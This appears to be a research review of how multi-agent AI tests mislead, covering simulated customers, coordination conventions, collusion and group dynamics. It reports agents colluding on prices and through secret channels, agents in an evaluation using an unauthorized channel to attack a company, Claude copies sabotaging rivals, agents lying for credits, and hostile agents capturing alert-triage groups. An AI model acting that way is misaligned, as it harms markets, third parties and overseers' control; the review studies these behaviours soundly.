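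When models played non-binary people or people with impaired vision, their answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to what its members wrote. For example, GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, answered a question about immigration by mentioning that it couldn't see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues argue that this pattern comes from the training data, because text that names a group is often written about its members rather than by them, and people seldom state their identity when they write about something else.

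The models also flattened the groups, giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. On a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three points. But the models flattened White men as well as minorities, so the experiment doesn't show that they flatten minorities more. The four models date from 2023, so Wang and colleagues' prediction that newer ones will have the same problems needs new tests.

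A test can also overlook minorities when its simulated people have no demographic persona. Developers often test a customer service agent by having a model play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared such simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Both groups dealt with the same GPT-4o agent on retail tasks such as returning an order. The researchers chose 18 tasks of varying difficulty, on which the agent averaged a 50 percent success rate with simulated customers.

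The table shows how the agent did with real customers. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with real and simulated customers on tasks of similar difficulty.

| Real customers | Age | Success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | All | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | All | 39.4% | 20.3 |
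| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated customers' average is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The gap between the dialects remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But all the AAVE speakers were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were White, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The AAVE group aged 55 and over had only 22 members. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

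Some of the calibration error would appear even with perfect simulated customers, because the researchers judged difficulty from only five runs per task, and a task that failed all five times may still be possible. This inflates the error for every group, so it doesn't explain why the error is larger for AAVE speakers.

The simulated customers also used polite phrases in 39 percent of their messages, compared with 20 percent for real customers, and followed their instructions more precisely. Seshadri and colleagues reviewed failed conversations and attributed 62 percent of the failures with real customers to the customer, but only 40 percent of those with simulated customers. Developers who rely on simulated customers may therefore do too little to help the agent handle misunderstandings.

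### Missed harm and false alarms

The claim that simulations miss the exploitation of real minorities is plausible but untested. Nobody profited from the failures in Seshadri and colleagues' study, and the weaker parties in the negotiation experiments were at a disadvantage because of their agents' models, not because of who their users were. Researchers could test the claim directly by having the same sales agent bargain with real members of a minority group and with personas meant to represent them, then comparing the losses. Using play money would make this reasonably safe.

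Personas can also make a test show harm that real people would not suffer. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that demographic descriptions can lead models to act out stereotypes. Suppose a model plays customers over 55 as confused and trusting, and 30 out of 100 buy a useless warranty, when only 2 out of 100 real customers that age would. The tester would greatly overestimate the danger, and the company might add checks that make it harder for older people to buy anything. None of the studies covered here measured how often such false alarms occur.

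The customer service results show why a persona based on age alone could give misleading test results. Among speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded slightly more often with people over 55 than with those under 35. Among AAVE speakers, its success rate was about 8 points lower with the older group. If the model played every older customer as struggling, the test would raise a false alarm about the Standard American English speakers, and if it played them all as capable, the test would miss the problems of the AAVE speakers.

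## Does sameness hide coordination failures or cause them?

Sameness can both hide coordination failures and cause them. Copies of one model often follow the same unwritten rules, so a test that uses only copies can miss clashes between agents with different rules. But copies can also fail because they reason alike, since some situations require agents to make different choices, as when they must take turns using a limited resource. Copies may also collude, for example by keeping prices high.

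### Rules that copies share

Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each swerves to its own left or right. They pass safely if both go left or both go right, and collide otherwise. If one company's robots always go right and another's always go left, each company can test its robots against copies and never see a collision, but the two companies' robots would collide every time they met. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a similar problem in which the robots can also slow down, an option that doesn't depend on a shared rule about which way to swerve.

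Researchers call a test self-play if agents meet copies of themselves or partners they trained with, and cross-play if they meet partners built or trained separately. The comparison comes from reinforcement learning research on zero-shot coordination, where agents must cooperate with an unfamiliar partner without agreeing on anything first. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained agents to play Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with partners that had learned separately by the same method. One agent hinted at a color to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

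Language models learn from human text, which might give them shared conventions that these agents lacked. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, neither of which affects the score, or remove the wall, which subtracts 5 points. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

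The light could stand for the cat or the dog. If Bob shares Alice's convention with probability q and makes a guess, using the light earns on average:

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, so the light is the better choice only if q is above 75 percent. The light earns zero points on average with a partner who is equally likely to follow either convention.

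Five models wrote programs that could play both roles. The table shows their average scores.

| Model | One program plays both roles | Two programs from the same model | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
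| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Testing Gemini or GPT only with copies of the same model would hide the problem completely, because their programs agreed with others from the same model but lost points with programs from different models. Claude's and DeepSeek's programs often clashed even with others from the same model, and a tester who let one program play both roles would miss this. The figures for two programs from the same model are rough because they come from only three pairs per model.

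Some programs paired the cat with the light being on. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, and paired the cat with off because "cat" comes before "dog" in the alphabet. Telling agents that they were playing a copy didn't help them agree. When GPT-5.2 chose Alice's moves directly instead of writing a program, it removed the wall about 75 percent of the time. After the researchers told it that Bob was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5 percent of the time. It nearly always turned on the light instead, whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't use the light to work out which animal it was.

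Telling all the models to avoid arbitrary conventions raised the average score when different models played together from −0.51 to 4.46. But in repeated games, agents given this instruction kept choosing the safe option instead of working out a convention that would have earned more.

Different models sometimes coordinate well. In another game with two equally good conventions, programs from different models averaged 9.53 out of 10, because nearly all of them matched the first letter with the first number. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) also found that scores in Hanabi didn't collapse when models were mixed. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams of one Grok agent and o4-mini agents scored in between. Self-play is therefore most misleading when a model's copies share a convention that other models don't use.

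Copies can also take a risk together more easily. In a stag hunt, players earn the most if they all hunt the stag, but anyone who hunts it without enough help does worse than by playing safe. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), a mixed group of agents from four model families never cooperated without messages, while a group from the same family cooperated 52.2 percent of the time. One-word messages raised the same-family rate to 100 percent and greatly increased cooperation in the mixed group. A tester who ran only the same-family group would underestimate how much a mixed group depends on communication.

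### When agents should choose differently

Agents that tend to choose alike are at a disadvantage when success requires different choices. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play one-round games without communicating. They told each agent only that the others ran on the same model. They scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 as a game-theoretic benchmark for players who can't coordinate.

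Most models beat the benchmark in games that reward matching choices, but several open models scored below −0.5 in games that reward different choices. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the benchmark in nearly every type of two-player game, so copies can learn to differ. Because of cost, the researchers ran only the 11 open models in larger groups. Eight of them fell below the benchmark when four to six agents chose between two options and crowding lowered the payoff.

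To see what crowding does to a shared resource, suppose ten agents can each request one unit of computing power per round, and the system can supply five. Each agent makes a request with probability 0.4, so the average is four requests, safely below capacity. If the agents choose independently, the probability of exactly k requests is:

P(k) = [10! / (k! · (10 − k)!)] · 0.4ᵏ · 0.6¹⁰⁻ᵏ

Adding the probabilities for six to ten requests gives 0.166, so the system overloads in about 17 percent of rounds when the agents choose independently. If all ten agents always choose alike, it overloads in 40 percent of rounds and is idle in the other 60 percent. The overloads are also worse, because every one involves ten requests, while more than nine in ten overloads under independent choices involve only six or seven.

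Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. With N agents, a request probability of p and a correlation of ρ between any two agents' choices, it is:

variance of total requests = N · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1) · ρ]

In the example, the variance rises from 2.4 when ρ is 0 to 24 when ρ is 1. A test that reports only average demand would show four requests in both cases.

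Correlation can make overload less frequent. If each agent makes a request with probability 0.8, average demand is eight, and independent choices overload the system in 97 percent of rounds. Identical choices overload it in only 80 percent, because in the other 20 percent no agent makes a request. Agents can therefore cause overload either by making the same choice in each round or by making requests too often.

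In Mori and Johnson's experiments, agents seem to have asked for a limited resource too often. Agents in groups of three or four repeatedly decided, without communicating, whether to request a unit of it. An agent gained a point for requesting when there was enough capacity or for staying out when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. The table shows the results for groups of three agents that shared a persona and competed for a single unit.

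| Persona | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-follower | 81% |
| Optimist | 89% |

Agents that independently made a request one-third of the time would overload the system in 25.9 percent of rounds. Mori and Johnson attribute the higher rates largely to similar reasoning, which leads agents to act together. But three agents that independently made requests about 80 percent of the time would overload the system roughly as often as the optimists did. By the paper's own measure, there was also little correlation between the agents' choices from round to round. The optimists' shared persona probably caused the overload by leading all of them to make requests too often. The agents in each group shared a persona, and the large models used for the groups came from three developers, so the experiment doesn't compare copies of one model with a mixed-model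 population.

In groups of four with two units available, large models overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds and small models in 53.8 percent, compared with 31.25 percent for random choices. Mori and Johnson warn that their 43 runs also differed in group size, capacity, personas and the method of adding randomness. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, and Mori and Johnson report no significance test for it.

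The 72.5 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with other results in the paper. An overload in these groups happens only when at least three of the four agents make a request, so at that rate the average agent would have contributed to an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. Yet the paper places 19 of 20 agents from its four-agent runs with large models in a category whose members averaged about 21 percent. The claim that larger models do worse needs a better-controlled test.

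### Copies on the same project

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents, each group running a single model, shared tasks and resources. In one experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. They wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. This approach made some sense for a single agent, but it failed because all the agents used it.

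Many of the agents also made the same choice when they had thousands of options. When 30 of them started building a game at once, 18 created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, and over half built either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws images by simulating light. These agents could talk to one another but still ran into similar problems. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claudes.

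Copies of a model can divide up work when the task allows them to specialize. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and specialized in particular types of flaw. When the agents ran on the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked alone on assigned sections found 21 using 6.5 million.

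Much of that advantage came from searching more places, since about half of the flaws the group found were outside the sections assigned to the solitary agents. Within those sections, Anthropic judged that the two methods found a comparable number of flaws per token. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the two methods together found more than either alone. Agents that start with identical instructions can evidently still develop useful differences.

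Work that depends on other agents' work is harder to divide. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game together. Agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed many conflicting changes to shared files, and these changes never made it into the game. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of their changes.

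Sharing a model doesn't prevent conflict when agents have incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own software as a rival's.

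How these conflicts ended depended on the model. Over 120 runs per model, 98 percent of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or never reached a settlement. The conflicting instructions started the fights, so the experiment isn't evidence that sameness causes conflict. It also didn't include mixed-model groups, which might have found it easier or harder to reach a truce.

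### Do copies collude on prices more easily?

To keep prices high without communicating, sellers have to settle on a price and predict how rivals will respond to a cut. Both should be easier when the sellers are copies of the same AI agent. Lee (2026) tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, using a simulated market with four sellers and a production cost of 1.00. Each seller earns 0.08 per round at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05.

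A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold theirs earns 0.34. If the others respond by competing from then on, that seller gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later round, so after two of those rounds it has lost more than it gained. Collusion can therefore be profitable for a patient seller even without an agreement.

Lee ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each combination of sellers, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The agents saw past prices but couldn't send messages. Lee measured collusion by how far average profit rose from the competitive level toward the monopoly level:

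collusion index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Markets made up of copies of one model scored 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that the sellers lost customers, so its low score doesn't indicate competition. The next table compares each mixed market's score with the average score of its models in single-model markets.

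| Sellers | Mixed market | Average with copies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Across all markets, the average was 0.31 for mixed sellers and 0.40 for copies, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest drop was in the market with all four models, but no difference in the table remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for seven comparisons. Lee also cites an earlier experiment on pairs of sellers, in which mixing developers didn't reliably reduce collusion.

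Which models are in a market may matter more than whether they differ from each other. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Gemini's high opening price tended to keep prices up, while Claude followed its rivals' prices down. Opening at the same high price sometimes hurt the Gemini sellers. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

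Differences in goals and information may weaken collusion more than differences between models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient agents running on DeepSeek-R1 raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The increase was 10 percent when one agent cared mainly about immediate profit, and 7 percent when one had less access to its rival's past prices. It was still 21 percent when a large version of the model was paired with a smaller one, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. Pairing an agent with a simpler learning algorithm reduced the increase to between 2 and 8 percent.

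Testers can vary the agents' instructions and data to test some of the differences that disrupt collusion, without adding a second model. A test with identical, patient agents would overstate collusion in a market where sellers have different time horizons, even if all the sellers use the same model.

Anthropic's pricing experiments show how readily copies of the same model can collude, but they don't show whether different models would collude less. Groups of three to eight Claude agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the cent on a public board.

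Agents can also collude on tasks other than pricing. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on cooperative tasks such as assigning software work or transferring hospital patients. They gave two of the agents a secret channel and measured both what the pair discussed and how much their actions hurt the group's result. With most models, agents showed some tendency to collude without being told to, but they often planned to collude and then chose harmless actions. A tester who read only their messages would overestimate the damage. The main tests measure how each model behaves when it has the chance to collude, so they don't settle whether copies of one model collude more easily than different models do.

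Copies have also coordinated harmfully outside their test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used an unauthorized channel to coordinate and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) argues that when a situation leads one copy to misbehave, others are likely to follow. Some of the agents did cite their peers' actions as a reason to continue.

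The incident is evidence that a uniform population has risks of its own, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a model. Anderson notes that agents probably found the channel only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, and that training to work under other agents may have made them more willing to follow the group.

### Which risks a single-model test gets wrong

The table covers uniform and mixed deployments in which the agents have the same instructions, goals and information as the ones tested. The entries for mixed deployments are partly inferences, because few experiments have compared the two kinds of deployment directly.

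| Risk | Deployed agents all run on the tested model | Deployed agents run on several models |
|---|---|---|
| Clashing conventions | About right if separate copies play each role | Understated |
| Overload from identical choices | About right | Overstated if the models choose differently |
| Price collusion | About right | Overstated or understated, depending on the models |
| Fights over incompatible instructions | About right | Unknown |
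| One bad decision repeated by many agents | About right | Overstated unless the models share the weakness |

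## Does an agent that behaves well among copies of itself behave well in mixed company?

A developer may test a model among copies of itself and then release it among other companies' agents. Experiments show that an agent can behave better or worse when the agents around it change. They provide much less evidence about the size of this effect, because most involve only a few agents or a single model.

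### Five towns with the same rules

Emergence World, a simulated town built by Akkil and colleagues, allows a direct comparison because the same models appear both among copies of themselves and in a mixed group. There were five worlds, each lasting 15 days and starting with ten agents. Four had a single model each, and the fifth had three Grok agents, three Gemini, two GPT and two Claude.

Agents lose energy constantly and die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Agents earn these by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. They can also steal credits, punch one another or set fire to buildings, which their instructions label as crimes. But the instructions also mention punching and intimidation as ways to gain influence, one of the needs an agent must maintain. The crime rates therefore measure how the models respond to a built-in temptation,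 not how often they would misbehave in an ordinary job.

All ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini worlds. In the Grok world they all died within four days, and in the GPT world within seven, because they neglected their own survival. Three of the ten survived in the mixed world. The table shows violations as a percentage of all actions.

| Model | Single-model world | Mixed world | Violations in mixed world |
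|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

The largest change was an improvement, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbors restrained the Grok agents. The Grok agents may instead have had fewer fights to join. In the Grok world, one agent punched another on the first day, the victim hit back at once, and within 90 minutes a third agent had turned to intimidation and theft. An agent that retaliates readily will commit fewer crimes if its neighbors aren't committing any, even if it is no more restrained than before.

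Roles may also have contributed, because each model's single-model rate covers all ten roles, while its mixed-world rate covers only the two or three it played. Gemini's roles included a conflict mediator instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", and Grok's included a scientist.

The other changes are too small to interpret. Gemini's rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, but the rates of its three agents in the mixed world ranged from 0.6 to 7.8 percent, and two of them committed 216 of that world's 237 violations. GPT-5-mini's apparent increase comes from comparing five violations with two.

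### Did the Claude agents turn coercive?

In a blog post about the experiment, Akkil and colleagues wrote that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in mixed company. The press repeated this claim. *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that the Claude agents "did contribute to the crime", and DigiconAsia wrote that they "began engaging in theft and intimidation".

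These statements are accurate, except that only one of the two Claude agents committed violations. The two took 8,168 actions in the mixed world, and three were violations, all by an agent called Kade on the tenth day. A Gemini agent had twice burned down both Kade's home and the library. Kade threatened that agent once and then stole from it twice.

Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent takes on the norms of the agents around it. Retaliation is a simpler explanation. The Claude world had no arsonists, so we don't know whether Kade would have behaved differently there after losing its home. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could have a Claude agent start the fires in an otherwise peaceful Claude world, or see whether Kade also steals from agents that haven't harmed it.

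Chance is also hard to rule out. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude world and 4,122 in the mixed one. At its mixed-world rate, Kade would commit 1.3 violations in 1,826 actions on average, and none about a quarter of the time. The other nine agents in the Claude world committed none either, which makes chance less likely, but Kade's three violations all came from one quarrel, so they amount to a single event.

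### No crimes, but the most lies

Claude had the fewest crimes of the models, and Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, described it as the safest. But Akkil and colleagues also looked for deception. They had a model flag possible lies and checked these against the town's records. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude world, 12 in the mixed world, five in the Gemini world, four in the Grok world and none in the GPT world. Typically, an agent with credits to spend told others that it had none left and would shut down without their help.

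This ranking is less certain than it looks. A lie told to five agents counts as five, and all 29 of the Claude world's flags came from about six episodes. The researchers reduced that count to 18 by excluding 11 flags for experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how the town would react. The Grok agents had only four days in which to lie. The model that flagged lies was a Gemini model, which may have made it more lenient toward the Gemini world.

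None of the confirmed lies in the mixed world came from a Claude agent. Claude agents behaved better in mixed company by this measure, but worse when measured by crimes. That world had only two Claude agents, so this could easily be a coincidence, but it shows that the direction of a change can depend on which kind of misconduct a tester counts.

Agents in the Claude world also agreed with each other unusually often. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of those votes were in favor, although the agents had been instructed not to vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85 percent as a sign of rubber-stamping. The proposals may have been good, but agents that approve almost everything would be a weak check on a bad proposal.

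Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the broad outcomes repeated, but their figures come from one representative run per world. They also used cheaper models, such as Gemini Flash and GPT-5-mini, so the developers' leading models might behave differently. The total for the mixed world is also uncertain, since the paper reports 237 violations and the blog post reports 352 crimes.

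### Company matters even among copies

Emergence World changes many things at once. Simpler experiments use the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't, and each agent remembers its recent rounds. No agent sees the whole group or is told to bring it to agreement.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language-model agents play this game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). The groups settled on a shared word anyway. As *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* summarizes the result, the winning word could be one that individual agents were unlikely to choose. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and it can arise even when individual agents have no preference.

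An agent with no initial preference between two words can still respond unevenly to the words it encounters. Suppose it picks each word half the time when its memory is empty, but switches to the first word after two encounters with it and to the second only after three. Testing the agent alone with an empty memory would reveal no bias, yet repeated encounters would push a group of these agents toward the first word.

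Flint et al. studied how this depends on group size. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory of up to five rounds, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run directly. They tested four models on 11 pairs of words, and every agent in a group used the same model.

Larger groups were more predictable. Groups of three GPT-4o agents choosing between the words "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60 percent of runs. The share rose to 72 percent for groups of ten, 98 percent for groups of 100 and 100 percent for groups of 1,000. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one, so the models' uneven responses decide it.

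The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Group size can also reverse the result. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Tests of single agents would also not predict some differences between models. When choosing between "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same individual preferences, yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his".

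Choosing a word is harmless in itself, and Flint et al. use "misalignment" here to mean only that a group departs from its members' preferences. Whether group size has similar effects on lying or collusion is still unknown.

### A few agents that never give way

A committed minority is a small group of agents that stick to one choice whatever the others do. An agent might do this because an attacker controls it, because it relies on a corrupted source, or because its owner set it up that way. The biased evaluator on the hiring panel that Ganesh and colleagues tested was a committed minority of one.

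In mathematical versions of the naming game, a committed minority can win over everyone else once its share of the population passes a tipping point. Niu, Doyle and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus formation*, found that this tipping point also depends on how firmly the minority is committed. According to *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), Ashery and colleagues found that committed minorities can overturn conventions among language-model agents too.

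A simple model shows where a tipping point comes from. Suppose everyone starts with choice A, except for a share c of agents committed to B. Each ordinary agent remembers its last five partners and copies the majority. If ordinary agents currently choose B with probability m, the probability that a partner chose B is:

φ = c + (1 − c) · m

An ordinary agent switches to B if at least three of its five partners chose it, so the next value of m is:

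new m = 10φ³(1 − φ)² + 5φ⁴(1 − φ) + φ⁵

In a very large population with 16 percent committed agents, m rises from zero and stops at about 8 percent. With 17 percent, it keeps rising until every agent chooses B. Removing the committed agents at that point would change nothing, because every agent's memory would contain only B. A tester who tried only 16 percent would conclude that the population was safe.

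### Forecasting an attack from ordinary behavior

Magistrali and Shani measured how agents respond to their partners instead of assuming that they copy the majority. Twelve copies of a small Llama model played security analysts who had to escalate an alert for human review or dismiss it. Pairs of agents gained points for making the same choice and lost points for differing. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with ones that always dismissed the alert.

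Being grouped with honest copies changed the agents' decisions even before the bad agents were added. Two of the alerts described nearly identical backup transfers. In the first, an unimportant log entry was missing. In the second, the entry had arrived late and matched the records. An agent on its own dismissed the first alert with a probability of 39 percent and the second with a probability of 34 percent. In a group of honest copies, the probabilities were about 26 and 54 percent. The comparison is approximate, because the single-agent figures average two orderings of the options, while the group always saw the same ordering. Even so, the gap grew from about 4 points to 28, and the second alert became the more likely to be dismissed.

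To forecast an attack, Magistrali and Shani used only logs from the honest rounds. For each number d of dismissals in an agent's memory, from zero to five, they calculated the average probability g(d) that the agent would dismiss the alert. They then put these values into the model in place of the majority rule:

new m = sum over d from 0 to 5 of P(d) · g(d)

P(d) is the probability that d of five partners dismissed the alert, given the number of bad agents. The forecast is the value of m for which the new m equals the old one. The table shows the forecasts for the alert with the late log entry, which the researchers fixed before running the attacks.

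| Bad agents among 12 | Forecast dismissal | Measured dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

All three forecasts were within one percentage point of the actual results. The results varied little, however, so a constant guess of 65 percent would have missed by only about 3 points on average. For groups of up to 48 agents, the same method came within 5 points, though its forecasts were usually too high. Forecasts based on watching agents together were more accurate than one based on testing a single agent with invented histories, which overestimated dismissal in the honest group by 18 points.

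The measured responses also explain why these groups could recover. Under the majority rule, a third dismissal in an agent's memory raises its probability of dismissing from 0 to 100 percent. Among the Llama agents, no additional dismissal raised it by more than about 18 points. Five times the largest increase is an upper limit on how much a change in m carries over into the next value of m, and for the Llama agents this limit was 0.90. Because the limit is below 1, any disturbance shrinks from round to round, and the group can settle at only one level. Bad agents raise that level, and it drops back once they leave. However, the estimate's range of 0.78 to 1.02 extends above 1, so a second stable level remains possible.

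The experiments mostly matched this prediction. After the researchers removed or replaced the bad agents, average dismissal moved back toward its original level, whether the attack had lasted five rounds or 30. But in all four runs where they removed the bad agents without replacing them, the group stopped being captured and later became captured again. Magistrali and Shani considered a group captured when at least three-quarters of its honest agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row.

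Clear rules protected the agents far better than good judgment did. When the instructions forbade dismissing an alert with a missing record, six bad agents out of 12 barely raised the dismissal rate above its usual 1 percent. The rate reached about 5 percent when the bad agents also gave reasons.

In one comparison, the attack increased dismissals of alerts by less when honest agents could see one another's reasons. But seeing those reasons also made the agents dismiss more alerts when there was no attack, so the groups reached capture sooner. A tester who measured only the increase caused by the attack would have recommended this defense, even though it left the groups more exposed.

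All of this comes from one small model, and the agents had instructions to match their partners. Magistrali and Shani also screened models from three other families, but those models' answers varied too little to test the forecast. Agents without a reward for agreement might resist a committed minority more easily.

### Does variety protect a group or expose it?

In the alert experiment, the agents in each group behaved differently but ran on the same model. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) varied both behavior and model. Three agents solved a problem separately, read one another's answers and revised their own over five rounds. Some panels included an agent that deliberately argued for a wrong answer.

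The clearest results come from Llama-3.1-70B agents on hard mathematics problems. The table compares a panel of three Llama agents with two panels in which the third agent was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. The first two columns cover the honest agents' first chance to revise their answers. A revision counts as harmful if it ends in a wrong answer, even if the earlier answer was also wrong.

| Third member | Answers revised | Revisions that were harmful | Final accuracy |
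|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 12% | 89% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss | 42% | 35% | 71% |
| Hostile gpt-oss | 44% | 90% | 22% |

Nilayam and colleagues emphasize that the hostile agent raised the harmful share by only about one point over the all-Llama panel, while the honest one cut it by 54. From these figures they calculate a break-even point:

break-even probability = benefit of an honest agent / (benefit of an honest agent + harm from a hostile one)

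By this formula, adding an outside model is worthwhile unless the chance that it is hostile exceeds 98 percent. That threshold is much too high, because the agents also revised far more often with a hostile partner, and harmful revisions rose from 11 percent of all answers to about 40 percent. An honest outsider raises final accuracy by 29 points and a hostile one lowers it by 20, so by that measure the break-even probability of hostility is about 59 percent. With GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, the effects on harmful revisions were in the same direction but smaller.

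Variety can also help a panel that already has a hostile member. The next table shows how often at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer, counting only problems that every honest agent solved correctly at first.

| Agents and problems | Three honest copies | Two honest copies, one hostile | One honest copy, one hostile, honest gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
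| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

Replacing one honest copy with a different honest model reduced the damage in all three settings. But the last column counts gpt-oss itself as one of the two honest agents, so part of the improvement may come from gpt-oss keeping its own answers rather than protecting its partner. gpt-oss is also probably better at mathematics than Llama-3.1-70B, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from adding a different model or a more able one. A different model only as able as Llama-3.1-70B might help less, and a stronger model from the Llama family might help as much.

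The problems all had answers that an agent could check, which makes it easier for an honest outsider to win an argument. Panels that judge job candidates or plans can't check their answers this way, so a confident hostile agent may do more harm there.

Testers therefore can't assume that a model will behave elsewhere as it does among copies of itself. They also don't know how large a difference to expect, since the best-documented changes range from a tenfold drop in Grok's violations to one quarrel involving a Claude agent. The published logs of Emergence World could help somewhat with estimating the difference. Every role exists in every world, so researchers could compare each agent in the mixed world with the agent that had the same role and model in a single-model world. Akkil and colleagues report that comparison only for Kade.

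## Do richer personas restore human variety?

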